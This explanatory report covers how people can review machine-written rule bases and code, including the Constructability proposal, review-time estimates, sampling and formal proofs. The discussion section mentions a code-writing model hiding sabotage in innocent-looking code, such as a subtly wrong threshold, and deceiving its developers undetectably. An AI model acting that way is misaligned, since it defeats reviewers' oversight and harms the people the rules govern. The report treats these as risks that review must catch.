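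In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) studied how language models handle rules that control who can open or change data in a cloud system. They found that the models explained such rules fluently but could not determine precisely what the rules allowed, even when asked to write rules that matched their own explanations.

The researchers built a tool, PolicySummarizer, that computes exactly which requests a set of rules allows. A language model then simplifies the result into a readable description. The tool measures how closely this description matches the rules by counting the requests each covers. If the match falls below a threshold the user has set, the tool shows the exact description instead.

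In a user study of a tool that describes in readable form which requests a set of rules allows, people reviewed changes to the rules. On the hardest part of the task, their accuracy rose from 39 per cent without the tool to 93 per cent with it, and they reported less mental effort. This is good evidence that reviewers do much better when they see an accurate account of what the rules do together. They still have to know which requests the organisation wants to allow. If the user has set the required match between the description and the rules below 100 per cent, the description may omit a few requests that the rules allow or include a few that they refuse.

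### A proposal to write advanced AI as plain code

*Constructability* (2024), by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon of the French AI safety centre CeSIA, proposes a much more ambitious use of machine-written code. Developers train today's AI systems by adjusting huge numbers of internal values, which people can't read. Segerie and Gédéon suggest having language models write advanced AI systems as ordinary code instead, one reviewable change at a time.

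Each change would be a "pull request", a proposed edit that others must accept before it takes effect. Language models and people would review the changes, and automatic tests would check each part of the program. Developers would keep the powerful model that writes the code in a secure laboratory and release only the audited program. If the program scored job applicants by their sex, a reviewer could find and delete that code.

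The most ambitious proposed use is for a language model to write a more capable successor to itself in plain code. The least ambitious is for it to write a transparent expert system that screens job applications without using protected characteristics. That system would be close to the rule bases that MYCIN's builders had in mind, except that a language model would write the rules.

Segerie and Gédéon argue that plain code can go further than most people expect. Before 2020, the chess program Stockfish used no deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, yet it played better than any human. Its rating rose by more than 700 points while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. They also cite Voyager, a system in which a language model wrote readable functions to play the game Minecraft. But they acknowledge that matching the best Go programs, or even an early language model such as GPT-2,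 may be extremely difficult without a large neural network, and they call this the central crux. Language models have become much better programmers since 2024, which supports their argument, but that may not be enough if no compact, readable program can do these tasks.

Researchers built a small prototype to recognise one type of flower, mostly daisies. It combined the results of separate detectors for petals, the central disk, leaves and stems. It was right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for an ordinary neural network of similar size and 50 per cent for guessing. Replacing the petal detector with another caused no noticeable loss of accuracy, which suggests that people could review and repair the parts separately. But each detector was itself a small neural network, so the prototype was not plain code. The researchers also had to sort the pieces of each image by hand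 because language models did it too unreliably.

Readers raised several objections in the discussion below *Constructability*, and one reader mentioned the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide harmful behaviour in code that looks innocent. To be sure of catching deliberate sabotage, a reviewer would have to catch every bug. A partial answer in the same discussion was to restrict the kind of code the model may write. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for example, requires a fixed limit on how many times a loop can repeat.

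If-then rules are a restricted kind of code, which makes it harder to hide sabotage in them. But sabotage could be as simple as a threshold of 20 where the guideline gives 30. A specialist who checked the rule against the guideline could spot the difference, but couldn't tell whether it was deliberate.

Another reader thought AI companies already planned something similar, since they intend to use secure AI systems to help with safety research. The reply was that the proposal relies on many specialised programs whose interactions people can see, and that both people and software supervise the code. A third reader wanted a demonstration with text instead of images. Someone also suggested involving many human and machine contributors, but the concern in reply was that weaker reviewers might make the system less safe.

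Segerie and Gédéon consider their safety argument weaker than their argument that the method is feasible. Companies would have to agree not to use their most powerful models directly, and Segerie and Gédéon call this arrangement very unstable. They also assume, as a working hypothesis, that the model writing the code is not deceiving its developers in ways that reviewers can't detect.

Reviewers would also have a great deal to read. Segerie and Gédéon estimate that someone who learned one concept a minute for 20 years would learn about 10 million concepts, which might take 100 million lines of code to express. They offer this as evidence that the task is finite, but a reviewer who read one concept a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 83 years to read them all. Segerie and Gédéon therefore expect language models to do much of the reviewing.

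### The hours that review takes

The same problem arises on a smaller scale in an ordinary rule base. Suppose a language model drafts 10,000 rules from a set of guidelines and a specialist spends five minutes reviewing each. The table shows how long this and some other kinds of review would take.

| What people review | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every rule, once | 10,000 × 5 minutes | 833 |
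| Every rule, by two people independently | 20,000 × 5 minutes | 1,667 |
| Rules that change in a year, if half of them do, as in XCON | 5,000 × 5 minutes | 417 |
| Every pair of rules | 49,995,000 × 1 second | 13,888 |
| A random sample of 300 rules | 300 × 5 minutes | 25 |

A specialist working 40 hours a week would need 21 weeks to read every rule once. Software can take over comparing pairs of rules, since anomaly checks don't depend on who wrote them.

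The five-minute review time is only an assumption. Pathologists using ripple-down rules needed 77 seconds per rule, but they were writing each one for a patient whose results were on the screen. The French housing team spent 170 hours on 7,000 lines, or about a minute and a half per line, including research, writing and checking. At that rate, a five-line rule takes about seven minutes, so a five-minute review of a machine-written rule would save less than a third of the time.

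A lawyer who works on a rule with a programmer also reviews it differently from a lawyer who receives it finished. In *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*, Merigoux (2022) gives the example of a programmer who assumes that every child belongs to one household. The lawyer asks about parents who share custody, and they look for the law that covers it. A lawyer who receives the finished rule has to notice the assumption without that conversation. The apartment-price experiments suggest that this may be harder, because people corrected a formula's mistakes better when they had made their own estimate first.

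Reviewing a sample saves time but can miss many errors. If 1 per cent of the 10,000 rules were wrong, a random sample of 300 would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of including none of the wrong ones. A sample with no errors is therefore good evidence that fewer than 1 per cent of the rules are wrong. But almost 100 rules could still be wrong, and one of them might set the dose of a dangerous drug. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong rule in the sample, whereas most of the law students who certified the Catala code missed at least one error.

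### Comparison with a proof that a computer checked

Mathematicians can accept a long machine-written argument without reading all of it if it is written in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. Merigoux and colleagues used a similar language for their proof about Catala's translation. The proof has about 3,500 lines, and a computer checks it in a few minutes. The theorem takes fewer than 20 lines.

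If a machine-written proof ran to 10 million lines, one person reading a line every five seconds would need about 13,900 hours to read it, or nearly seven working years. If a computer checks the steps, people only have to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted, that the definitions behind it are right, and that the proof relies on no extra assumptions. If a definition were wrong, the computer would certify a proof of something else.

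A rule base seldom has such a short statement to check it against. "Every patient gets the right dose" is short, but a computer can't check it until somebody defines the right dose for every patient, and that definition is the rule base itself. Merigoux describes the same difficulty with laws that set out a calculation step by step. To prove the code matches the law, somebody would first have to translate the law into a formal language, and that translation could contain the same mistakes as the code.

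Merigoux suggests looking for a higher-level statement of what the law is meant to achieve. One article of the French social security code states that family benefits depend on household income and the number of dependent children, and another gives the formula. A program can check that the formula depends on both. Specialists could write similar statements for medical rules and other benefits.

| Statement to check | An error it would expose | An error it would miss |
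|---|---|---|
| Every patient gets exactly one dose | Two rules that give the same patient different doses | One rule that gives the wrong dose |
| A patient with fewer white blood cells never gets a higher dose | The ONCOCIN table that gave 25 per cent of the dose at a count of 1,600 and 100 per cent at 1,400 | Thresholds that are all 500 too low |
| A patient with weaker kidneys never gets a higher dose | "Above 30" in place of "below 30" | A threshold of 30 that should be 40 |
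| Nobody loses Medicaid for a reason that the law does not list | Colorado's "not in an approved facility" | A lawful reason with the wrong income limit |

A solver can check each of these statements for every possible patient or applicant, including those no tester thought of. Writing 20 such statements, at an hour each, would take specialists 20 hours instead of 833. They would still have to check thresholds and amounts against the guideline or the law, because a wrong number can satisfy every statement in the table.

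Proving that real software matches its description can be difficult. Merigoux recounts that researchers tried to prove that the code of Parcoursup, the French national university admissions system, matched the published description of its method, but technical difficulties prevented them from finishing.

Specialists can also test a rule base on cases they have worked out by hand. Merigoux reports that this is the main method in the French administration, and that it suits lawyers because they are used to applying the law to particular people. But the French income tax program has thousands of inputs, so lawyers can't write a test for every combination that matters.

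Sometimes the law is ambiguous and no court has ruled on the point. A tax office still has to choose an interpretation before taxes are due, and the software then applies it to everyone. Merigoux proposes that a special court rule on invented cases before the software goes into use. Its decisions would carry less weight than rulings on real disputes, but they would give programmers and lawyers something to check the rules against.
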